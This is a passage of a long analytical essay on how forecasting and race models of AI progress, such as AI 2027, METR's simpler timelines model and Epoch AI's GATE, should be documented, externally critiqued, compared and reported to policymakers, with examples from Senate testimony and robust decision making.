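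Extra detail also makes a model slower to run. Estimating Sobol indices can take thousands of runs, which is impractical if each one lasts for days. Puy and colleagues suggest that people may trust very detailed models partly because nobody can run them often enough to find out how uncertain they are. For a slow model, an analyst can at least test a few very different combinations of inputs and build a small version of the part that drives the result.

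The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can list every possible structure. If an analyst compares three equations, the truth may lie outside the range of their results. Saltelli and colleagues write that even an apparently perfect analysis "is no assurance against error". An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing rival structures that disagree about causes, not just about the shape of a curve, and by including at least one that a serious critic of the model would defend. The modeller who restructured Carlsmith's calculation took the idea about timing from other people's work on AI safety and only had to model it. Critics may already know which structure is missing, but they can add it only if they can see how the original model works.

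## Opening a model to outside inspection

Hundreds of people reviewed the text of AI 2027 before its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. They included AI researchers, economists and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about AI progress. But the faulty speedup formula was in the code, and it was still there when the group published the model. titotal found it within about two months by running the program. Reading a text and running a program turn up different mistakes, so modellers who want outsiders to find both kinds have to publish their code as well.

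### What to publish

Equations belong in the main text because they let a reader check results by hand. For example, a reader with a pocket calculator can find the mismatch between the formula and the worked example in GATE's documentation. The code also has to be public and runnable, since it can contain rules that are missing from the text, such as the one that links Davidson's thresholds.

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its faults. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, is by someone who had already gone through the AI 2027 code. This reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange it was. The reader also missed several other problems, including, as the response acknowledges, that the curve shown to the public didn't match the one in the simulation.

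Every number also needs a label showing whether the modellers measured, borrowed or guessed it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model that Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours as a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. Kwa describes the values as educated guesses, based on other models and on asking around. He borrowed his figures for the growth of computing power, which agree with Epoch AI's estimates for the next few years and approximate the AI Futures Model's projection after 2030. A reader who knows this won't count Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model as separate evidence about computing power.

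A change log should give the date and reason for each change and its effect on the result. In 2025 Lifland revised the AI 2027 timelines forecast without announcing it, and later apologised. titotal happened to notice the new version, but another critic could have spent weeks on a model that its makers had already replaced. Old versions should also stay online, because people need them to score earlier forecasts.

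### What an interactive site leaves out

Epoch AI's playground for Davidson's model, the sandbox for *GATE* and the AI Futures Model's website all let visitors change inputs and watch the results. This is the easiest way to explore a complicated model, but it can mislead. The sliders change only parameters, so someone who moves every slider and gets the same conclusion each time may decide that the conclusion is robust without having tested the model's equations.

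In the published review, Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt asked for presets closer to the views of people who expect a faster takeoff. He also suspected that no settings could make GATE fit such a takeoff. Presets would help only if its equations can represent those views.

A model's website can show some of the model's structural choices. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Model's site has a dropdown menu that lets visitors choose how the model sets the level of AI needed for the Automated Coder. The site could also list the structural choices that visitors can't change.

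Kwa's list of differences from the AI Futures Model is a good example to follow. One item concerns the S-shaped curve for the share of coding work that AI can do. In the AI Futures Model, this curve has a default ceiling of 105 percent, so AI does all the coding at the point where a curve with a ceiling of 100 percent would have reached only 95 percent. Kwa finds the 105 somewhat arbitrary and uses a curve that approaches 100 percent without reaching it, so people always have some work left. Few visitors would guess this difference from a graph of dates.

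### A documentation standard from ecology

Ecologists faced a similar problem with agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as animals or firms, each following its own rules. Early descriptions were often too incomplete for anyone to rebuild the models. In 2006 a group of modellers proposed a standard format for describing them, called ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details"). Grimm, Railsback and colleagues updated the format in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (2020) and argued that most of it would suit any simulation.

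An ODD description has seven elements in a fixed order. A RAND simulation of competing AI blocs would be a natural candidate. It describes each bloc by how advanced its AI is, how widely it has deployed that AI, and how much hardware and capital it has. For a simulation like this, the seven elements would require the following:

| ODD element | What an AI race simulation would have to state |
|---|---|
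| 1. Purpose and patterns | The question it is meant to answer, and the real patterns it should reproduce, such as how quickly followers have caught up with leaders |
| 2. Entities, state variables and scales | Who the players are, what describes each one, and how long a time step lasts |
| 3. Process overview and scheduling | What happens in each step and in what order, including whether rivals move together or in turn |
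| 4. Design concepts | What players want, what they can see of their rivals, whether they learn or look ahead, and where chance enters |
| 5. Initialization | Where each player starts, including the leader's head start |
| 6. Input data | Outside data that the program reads as it runs, such as a projection of chip supply |
| 7. Submodels | Every equation and parameter value, with the basis for each |

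The third and fourth elements would reveal whether a rival can respond and what it can see, the assumptions that separate Tan's model from Fudenberg and Koh's. The fourth covers 11 concepts. The most important, according to Grimm and colleagues, is which behaviour the modeller imposes through fixed rules and which arises from the agents' own choices. If the programmer has told the simulated companies to race, their racing is an input. If language models play the companies, the seventh element should include the exact prompts and model versions, since either can change the result.

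By November 2019, the original ODD paper had 2,258 citations on Google Scholar, but the share of agent-based modelling papers using the format had grown significantly only in the life sciences. Many ODD descriptions still lack the detail needed to rebuild the model. Grimm and colleagues think this is because modellers tend to describe the model in their heads. Their motto is "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does". Following this advice would have helped the AI 2027 forecasters, who called some runs "exponential" although the program made those runs accelerate too.

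Full descriptions are also long, often five to ten pages or more, and end up in a supplement, where reviewers may read them less carefully. The 2020 update therefore adds a standard short summary for the main article, and *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (Grimm 2020) provides checklists for writers. But the format covers only what is in the program. A description of a race simulation could include all seven elements without mentioning that the players can't suffer a catastrophe, so modelers should also list the causes they left out.

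### Inviting attack

Red-teaming works better if the modellers decide in advance who will attack the model, what access the attackers will have, what counts as a successful attack, and who must respond and by when.

The attackers should include people who are likely to disagree. When Carlsmith collected outside reviews of the report behind the six-step risk model, he included a few reviewers because they had well-developed views more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. Attackers also need the code, the data and someone who can answer their questions. Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model doesn't use a simpler formula to combine labour and computing power, and learned that the simpler formula would give infinite progress from infinite computing power, which Lifland considered implausible.

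The AI Futures Project's bounty programme offers $100 for finding an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also offers at least $250 for changing the group's mind on an important forecast so much that it would have written the scenario substantially differently. The group also offers to bet against people who disagree with a forecast. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that the group paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each for the criticisms behind most of its two-year revision of the AI 2027 forecast.

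It is sensible to pay critics more for a finding that changes the forecast than for one that corrects a slip. For a model that supports a policy, the most valuable finding would be a plausible change to the model that reverses the recommendation. Someone other than the modellers should judge such findings, because a "change our mind" standard leaves the decision with the people who have the most reason to resist.

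Lifland and Kokotajlo first answered titotal in a comment. The full response appeared only when the group was about to release its next model, which came out in December 2025, six months after the critique. That pace is workable for a forecasting group but too slow for a ministry with a decision due next month. A red-teaming agreement should therefore name the person who must reply, set a deadline, and require the modellers to publish any objection they haven't answered by then.

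Epoch AI published the reviews of GATE, including a harsh one by Greenblatt, who says at the start that it took about three hours. Every published review should include the time spent on it, because "outside experts reviewed the model" could mean anything from three hours reading a PDF to three weeks working with the code.

#### Who pays the critics

Most critics work unpaid, and few people have both the skill and the time. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi points out that titotal had planned to ignore AI 2027 and looked closely only because it kept spreading, partly through a video with millions of views. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the errors showed that such work needs traditional peer review. thezvi answers that the public exchange was the peer review and that it worked.

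Outside inspection did work in this case, but the forecast was one of the most famous in the field, and a great many people had already seen the original dates. A model that circulates quietly inside a government may never attract a critic like titotal, so someone has to assign and pay its reviewers.

Some organisations have paid more than a token sum. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a 2023 competition that awarded $225,000 to six entries, an average of $37,500 each. For *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project employed a part-time consultant over the course of a year, mostly to criticise drafts and suggest improvements. It then asked the consultant to publish any remaining objections alongside the scenario. The consultant did so without showing the group the text, and told readers about the payment. One objection was that the scenario treats a US-China race as the default, which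 is a structural assumption. Payment may soften a critic, but readers could see these objections on the day the scenario came out.

AI reviewers are a cheaper option, costing from less than a cent to a few dollars per review, depending on the AI model. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* describes how *The Unjournal*, which pays people to evaluate research, tested whether AI can do the same job. The AI reviewers missed some criticisms and raised generic ones, so they work best as a first pass before people spend time on a paper. Newer AI models may do better.

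#### Whether attack deters publication

titotal called the AI 2027 timeline models "bad" in the title of the critique. thezvi thought this was needlessly harsh for such a careful piece of work. The AI researcher Neel Nanda defended it, because many people read only the title and the critique was meant to lower the prestige of the models. The AI Futures Project worries that modellers could be intimidated into publishing nothing.

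That would be a loss, because people would still act on their private guesses, which nobody could check. In this case the critique didn't silence the group, which went on to publish a more detailed model. titotal had shown Lifland a draft and published the code for the critique's graphs, and a commenter later proposed a fix for the speedup formula. Sending the modellers a draft a week or two before publication takes a critic little effort and prevents some needless quarrels. It is a better way to prevent them than softening the conclusions, which would hurt readers.

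### Rebuilding a model from its description

A stricter test is to give someone only the write-up and ask them to reproduce the main result. Kwa's model is short enough to try this on. Its equations are

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

Here S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half, and v sets how quickly f rises after that. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when f is one half, each of those tasks gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

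If each input is set to the middle of its published range, and the first equation is scaled so that software efficiency is growing fivefold a year in January 2026, as Kwa assumes, AI can do 99 percent of research tasks by about August 2032 or about the start of 2033. There are two dates because Kwa has computing power growing 2.6-fold and staff doubling every year "until 2029", which could mean the start or the end of that year. Kwa's own median, from many runs with random inputs, is late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 further down.

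This is a fairly good result for the write-up, since its equations and ranges produce the main date. They aren't enough to reproduce the spread of dates, because Kwa drew each input from a triangular distribution. That requires a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, and the write-up gives only the lowest and highest. Anyone who wants the most likely values has to open the code notebook Kwa published with it. Even a failed rebuild is useful, because it shows what the description omits.

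Rebuilding matters more now that AI writes so much code, because a modeller may publish a program that nobody has read line by line. An AI can also rebuild the program easily, but if the same AI wrote the original, both versions may contain the same misreading, so a different AI or a person should do the rebuild.

Modellers can also publish tests whose answers someone worked out without the program. In Kwa's model, suppose that f stays fixed while staff and computing power keep growing at their rates before 2029. The growth rate of software efficiency should then settle at the level where

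β × growth of S = α × growth of L + ζ × growth of C

With continuous growth rates and the midpoint of each range, efficiency grows about 3.4-fold a year in the long run, whatever its starting value. If the program settles at a different rate, it has a bug, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Several teams, one question

Climate scientists compare models by having research groups run the same experiments, such as simulating an identical rise in carbon dioxide. Differences in the projected warming then come from the models. Energy modellers run similar comparisons.

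Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published the best-known many-analyst study in 2018. Twenty-nine teams used the same dataset to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. If only one team had done the analysis, readers would not have known how much the answer depended on the choice of method.

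AI forecasting doesn't seem to have had an exercise like either of these. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth. But the forecasts don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's covers world output, for example, while McKinsey's covers productivity in 47 countries. These differences may explain some of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

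Kwa's model is the closest case, because it addresses the same question as the AI Futures Model with a different structure. Kwa leaves out time horizons, after finding that the parameter for their acceleration could move the AI Futures Model's predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model still predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032, and METR presents this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification.

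This is some support, but much less than a separate team starting from scratch would provide. Kwa began with the AI Futures Model, and the AI Futures Project took many of its modelling choices from Davidson, so an early error could have reached all three models. Kwa believes that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That belief comes from trying variations on one model, and it would be more convincing if it came from people who reject that model's basic assumptions.

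A proper comparison of the models wouldn't be hard to organise. The AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and Forethought could each run their models with the same projection of computing power and the same definition of full automation, then repeat the run with the supply of chips frozen. The second run would show the largest structural difference between the models, because Epoch AI's model, GATE, has no direct link from better AI to faster research.

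### Joint work by people who disagree

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence could settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one in April and May 2023 between a group sceptical of AI risk and a group concerned about it. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI were about 20 percentage points apart. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would be expected to close only about 1 point of that gap. The groups were much closer on whether AI would do some kind of severe harm within a thousand years, with median estimates of 30 and 40 percent.

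The clearest recent case is an exchange between the forecasters behind AI 2027 and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint article, which the others revised until it represented their views.

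In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 forecasters agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best people. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about how it could arise. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it requires feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. The AI 2027 forecasters expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI automates AI research. A takeoff model with no term for real-world feedback is built on the assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, and users can't remove that assumption by adjusting the model's sliders.

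Joint statements can go out of date quickly. Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 forecasters agreed "only barely". A year later, at least one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought roughly this level of AI would probably arrive before 2028, so they would presumably no longer sign that part of the article.

Agreement about the near future also makes the longer-term dispute harder to settle, because events that both sides expect can't show which is right. The two groups said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish their views. A simpler way to cooperate is to score past forecasts together, as the AI Futures Project, the AI Digest and Epoch AI did in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses a survey of forecasts for that year.

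In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground with AI 2027 is hard to find, and argue that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. But the two groups didn't need to compromise about the long run to write their joint article in Asterisk. Both want independent audits of the most advanced AI, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments that can track what the companies are doing. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, so a government could require companies to disclose such progress without first deciding whose forecast to believe.

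## Reporting a model's result to a decision maker

Most people who act on a model's result learn about it from a summary. In a 2026 brief on automated AI research, IFP, a technology policy think tank in Washington, told policymakers that METR had used a simple model based on recent trends to estimate that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The first trend the brief describes is the growth of time horizons.

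The estimate is the median from Thomas Kwa's model, so about half of the runs give a later date. The retelling kept the word "simple" but left out that the estimate is a median and that the inputs involve guesswork. Kwa's model also doesn't include time horizons, so a policymaker who hears that they are growing faster might wrongly expect the estimate to change.

This slip probably does little harm. IFP adds that the data don't show when full automation will come, and it recommends measures that should be useful even if it never does. But the slip shows how a careful organisation can drop an assumption. Modellers put the result in the abstract and most of the conditions in the body. An analyst quotes the abstract, and a speechwriter then takes one number from the quote. Conditions are easier to cut than the number because the sentence still makes sense without them, and listeners then supply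 their own assumptions.

### AI 2027 in Washington

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, suggested reading AI 2027 as an 80th percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one in five chance that events go at least that fast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the AIs having the particular goals they have in the story. If speed and goals were independent, the chance that events go at least that fast and the AIs have those goals would be 2 to 4 percent.

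The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published an early retelling of the AI 2027 scenario for policymakers. It presented the scenario as predictions in the title, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027*. The group acknowledged that the scenario's authors were uncertain, but then pointed to recent news and called AI 2027 "a timeline we need to take seriously".

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario too, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Vance whether the United States could pause if AI was getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Both the danger and the race described in the scenario had reached the White House. Tan's race model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ in whether they assume a rival would respond to restraint, which Vance treated as an open question.

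The forecast date was reported less accurately. After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, newspapers reported that the forecast had been pushed back, under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. Several had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

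Comparing a forecast's most likely date with its median can create a false impression of delay. Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster's median was five years away, with a long tail of later dates (a lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.8). The most likely date is 2.6 years away, in late 2027, while the median is in 2030. A journalist who compares the two will report a delay of more than two years, although the forecast hasn't changed.

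Part of the delay was real, because the group had also corrected and rebuilt its model. But the confusion did harm. Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* describes Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, as angry at having been misled. Marcus is a critic of the scenario, so Krishnan might describe his reaction differently. Still, an official who had been given the date with its 80th percentile label would have had less reason to feel cheated by a later median.

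#### What the senators heard

On September 30, 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In the five-minute statement, later published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Kokotajlo presented this as a personal guess, which made the uncertainty clear, but didn't specify in the statement whether the estimate allows for government intervention. The dates published by Kokotajlo's group assume no intervention, and senators who are considering one need to know whether the 50 percent does too.

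Kokotajlo also proposed cutting the share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent, which he expected to slow them significantly. A rough estimate from Gan's formulas is that the cut would lengthen an 18-month takeoff to about 28 months if compute kept doubling every six months. The value of the extra ten months depends partly on what other countries do in the meantime.

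The statement didn't mention China, although the group's July plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Senators supplied their own assumptions about China. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Joni Ernst as saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Rick Scott also insisted on staying competitive, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

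Ruben Gallego disagreed, and asked why a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents run wild. This is a reason to expect China to control its AI at home, but it is weaker evidence that China would slow its research, because a government can do one without the other. Some senators had come to assume an answer to the question Vance left open, and the hearing gave them little to test that assumption with.

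Legislators can also make a structural assumption without using a model. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict. Armstrong and colleagues build the same trade-off into their definition of a team's score. Jack Clark of Anthropic disagreed with Johnson, arguing that seat belts and airbags had helped the car market grow, while Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, agreed with him. Clark's example concerns what customers will buy, so it doesn't settle whether testing delays a release. Someone briefing the committee could have explained that whether safety slows development affects whether a race is dangerous.

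The proposal for a national project to build AGI similarly omits an assumption about how rivals would respond. Axios (2025) reported that a commission advising Congress wanted a project like the Manhattan Project so that the United States would build AGI first. According to Semafor, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors objected that such a push might provoke a preemptive strike by China. Anyone presenting the recommendation should also state the assumption behind it, whether that is that a rival would accept defeat, race harder or attack.

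### The reception of Plan A

The AI Futures Project explained at the launch of *AI 2040: Plan A* that "Plan A" means the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and allow dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. The AI Futures Project lists the plan's assumptions on a separate page.

Axios kept the main conditions, reporting the 2040 date, the need for a verified agreement among the major powers, and Kokotajlo's admission that the audience would probably not listen. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause lasting "a couple of years". That may be accurate for one stage of the plan, but it omits that the plan delays superintelligence by ten years. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, had told Axios that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

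Both accounts kept the assumption that world leaders cooperate, and Semafor's columnist compared the plan to a fairy tale because of it. Lawfare describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by working out in detail how it might go. Cooperation is the plot of the scenario, so nobody can retell the story without it. A story can therefore show readers a structural assumption that they would miss in an equation, although they may reject the whole argument if they find the story implausible.

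Readers of Astral Codex Ten noticed a different assumption, that AI will progress fast. Several asked what harm the plan would do if it doesn't. One replied that a needless slowdown would mean a few more years of familiar problems, and another that enforcement could do serious harm. A sceptic of fast takeoff offered to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 percent, put more than 20 percent of workers out of a job, or produced a proven security threat far beyond those so far. Thresholds like these are useful to a government because it can watch for them while the dispute about models continues. But they may be crossed too late if a takeoff lasts only a year or two.

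### How officials read uncertainty

Words convey probabilities poorly. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but learned that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

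Numerical probabilities can work better than verbal ones. In survey experiments reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, 2017), national security professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But using numbers made the professionals more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves. These results support giving officials numbers and asking how those numbers were produced.

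Anyone reporting a number needs to include the condition it depends on. The condition is most likely to be kept when the same sentence also gives the result for the opposite case, because removing the condition then means deleting half of the sentence, including a result. For example, Chan and colleagues' result could be reported as "If a fixed supply of chips doesn't hold back research, AI progress could become ten times faster within 18 months of full automation, but if it does, progress could slow down."

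### A one-page form

A reporting form for the whole result can state the conclusion, the two or three assumptions that would reverse it if changed, the evidence for each assumption, who disputes it, and what observation would settle the matter.

A race result can be reported like this: "Roussel and colleagues conclude that two equal states can both pause work on superintelligence, with neither gaining by racing alone. They calculated this for a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, in which a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good."

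| Assumption | What reverses the conclusion | Evidence | Who disputes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe | A risk below about 11 percent | Surveys of AI researchers | Other surveys have medians of 5 to 10 percent | Probably nothing soon; records of serious incidents would help |
| Each state expects the other to pause | A firm belief that the rival will race | None in the model | Ernst expects China to continue | Whether China accepts inspections that could detect a secret project in time |
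| Only two states matter | A third state that keeps racing | Talent and computing power are concentrated | Roussel and colleagues list it as a simplification | How far behind the best models from other countries are |

The first row deserves an official's attention. The surveys that Gan cites would reverse the conclusion if their medians also applied to a race.

For a takeoff result, take Chan and colleagues' conclusion that progress becomes ten times faster within about 1.5 years once AI does all the research on AI software:

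| Assumption | What reverses the conclusion | Evidence | Who disputes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra AI labour makes up for a fixed supply of chips | Halving r, the return to research effort | Whitfill and Wu: easy to replace chips, hard to replace experiments | Eth and Davidson, who halve their own estimate of r | Trials that vary researchers' compute at random |
| r stays well above 1 as software improves | A fall below 1 | Past progress in three subfields of AI | Davidson and Houlden, whose range starts at 0.4 | Companies' records of research effort and efficiency gains |
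| AI can do all of the research | Tasks that still need people | In Epoch AI's test, the best model without knowledge of the human method made 15 percent of its gain | The AI Futures Project expects such an AI in 2027 | An AI that invents a training method as good as a new human one |

However a result is reported, it also needs a date and an expiry date, because forecasts change. Kokotajlo told the Senate there were even odds of reaching one milestone by the end of 2028, and by November the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a similar milestone would probably come in 2027.

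The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on analysis, was first published in 2015. It grew out of a review of government models that followed the cancellation of a rail franchise award in 2012, when the Department for Transport found errors in its own modelling. The book gives separate roles to the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst, and whoever checks its quality. It calls for checks in proportion to what depends on the result, and for analysts to explain uncertainty and limitations to the people who will use their work.

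By the Aqua Book's standard, the form should also name whoever checked the model independently and state how long the check took. But the Aqua Book is mainly for analysis that a department commissions. Outsiders build most race and takeoff models, often with a policy in mind, so the official needs to know who disagrees with the modelers as well as whether the arithmetic is right.

### Choosing a policy that survives several models

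When experts can't agree on a model, officials can choose a policy without first choosing a forecast. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with candidate policies and test each one under many models and settings. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, revise the policy, and test it again. They prefer a policy that does acceptably in most cases to one that is best in a single case. They often compare policies by regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best result available in the same case.

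The small race game from earlier can show how this works. The prize is 10, a dangerous AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 to each side, and a safe one has no such chance. A rival either holds back when the government does or never stops. Checking what the rival is doing costs 1, and so does testing whether the AI is dangerous. The table gives the regret in each case:

| Policy | Dangerous, rival responds | Dangerous, rival never stops | Safe, rival never stops | Safe, rival responds | Worst |
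|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Pause | 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause if the rival does | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Pause if the rival does and the AI fails the test | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across the first three cases, pausing if the rival does looks excellent because its regret never exceeds 1. It does badly in the fourth case, where both sides hold back from a technology that was safe. Adding the safety test fixes this with only a small loss. This kind of policy depends on both checks working and producing results in time, so it needs investment in monitoring and testing first.

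The choice of cases can determine which policy counts as robust. This applies to the policy tests for Europe by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios, built mainly on whether AI research automates itself quickly and whether a single actor dominates. In Plateau, progress slows. In Big AI, a few firms dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete. In Diplomacy, governments coordinate after an incident or a credible warning. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development. Each scenario has two endings and a stated list of assumptions.

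CFG's *AI Preparedness* begins with more than forty policies. Evaluators scored each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and voted for their top ten. The twenty policies CFG kept include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, special zones for building data centres, AI-powered cyber defence, and research on AI safety.

This is the evaluators' judgment, not the result of model runs, so "robust" means that they expected a policy to do well. Publishing the assumptions and ten endings is a strength, but the list of scenarios also contains assumptions. It presents the five as alternatives, while AI 2027 describes an arms race and a takeoff at the same time. A policy that works for each separately might fail when both happen together, for example because a government has to negotiate during a takeoff that lasts only months.

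None of the five scenarios, as *AI Preparedness* summarises them, is defined by a catastrophe that ruins everyone. Expanding European computing power might look like a less robust policy if evaluators had to count any danger it adds. In the Plateau scenario, progress also stalls by late 2026, but METR measured an acceleration inside Anthropic at that time. Progress could still plateau later, but a policy shouldn't get much credit for doing well under a stall that didn't happen.

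CFG also warns against picking single options from the twenty, because they depend on each other and a partial version could fail. Europe is quite likely to adopt only some of the options, so a further test should remove a few at a time to show which are still worthwhile alone.

In some disagreements, no policy works well under both views. Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, argue that compromise is unlikely to work. Restricting who has powerful AI may help to contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates markets and power, which they consider the greater danger. Spreading AI widely reduces that concentration but may make a superintelligence harder to contain. They accept that transparency helps with both dangers. IFP similarly favours measures that have few drawbacks or clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. For harder choices,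 it would set thresholds in advance and shift resources away from the riskiest research only after AI crosses one.

### Should a badly founded model guide a decision?

titotal would keep models like the AI 2027 one away from such decisions altogether. Physicists take a model seriously when it has strong conceptual support or has matched data, and titotal found neither in the timelines model. People were nevertheless changing careers and savings plans because of it. titotal thinks the forecast's apparent rigour makes it more dangerous than an ordinary story, and recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty about AI.

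A critic who works in AI governance agreed that the forecast had technical faults but rejected the advice. The critic argued that someone who ignores the forecast still acts on a model, such as the belief that next year will resemble this one, and nobody has checked that model either. Most people were doing nothing about AI, so the critic considered overreaction the smaller problem. The critic also doubted that robust plans exist for much of governance, because what is possible within five years differs so much from what is possible within fifty. Waiting for better models could use up the time a government has to act.

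Before titotal, the economist Robert Pindyck made a similar case against models that estimate the economic harm from climate change. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that modellers choose important inputs, such as the discount rate, almost arbitrarily, and that the functions that turn warming into economic damage have no real basis in theory or data. He also argued that the models reveal little about a climate catastrophe, the outcome that matters most, and concluded that the precision of their results is an illusion.

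Pindyck wanted governments to put a price on carbon without waiting, and proposed basing it on rough estimates of how likely and how costly a catastrophe would be. This approach is still a model, but it is short enough for an official to see every judgment in it.

Other economists defended the larger models in 2017. John Weyant argued that they are useful for exploring what follows from different assumptions and for comparing policies, even if nobody should treat their output as a prediction. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock pointed out that US agencies need a figure for the harm from carbon emissions to weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. Regulators had earlier left the benefit of reducing emissions out of a fuel economy rule, in effect valuing it at zero, and an appeals court objected that its value was "certainly not zero".

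This last defence is weaker for AI because no regulation requires a date for superintelligence or a price per unit of AI research, so an official can often act without the number that Pindyck and titotal distrust most. Weyant's defence applies better to AI. A minister can't learn from Whitfill and Wu's two estimates whether software progress will explode, but can learn that the answer depends on whether AI labour can replace experiments. The minister can then fund a trial to test whether it can, without believing either estimate.
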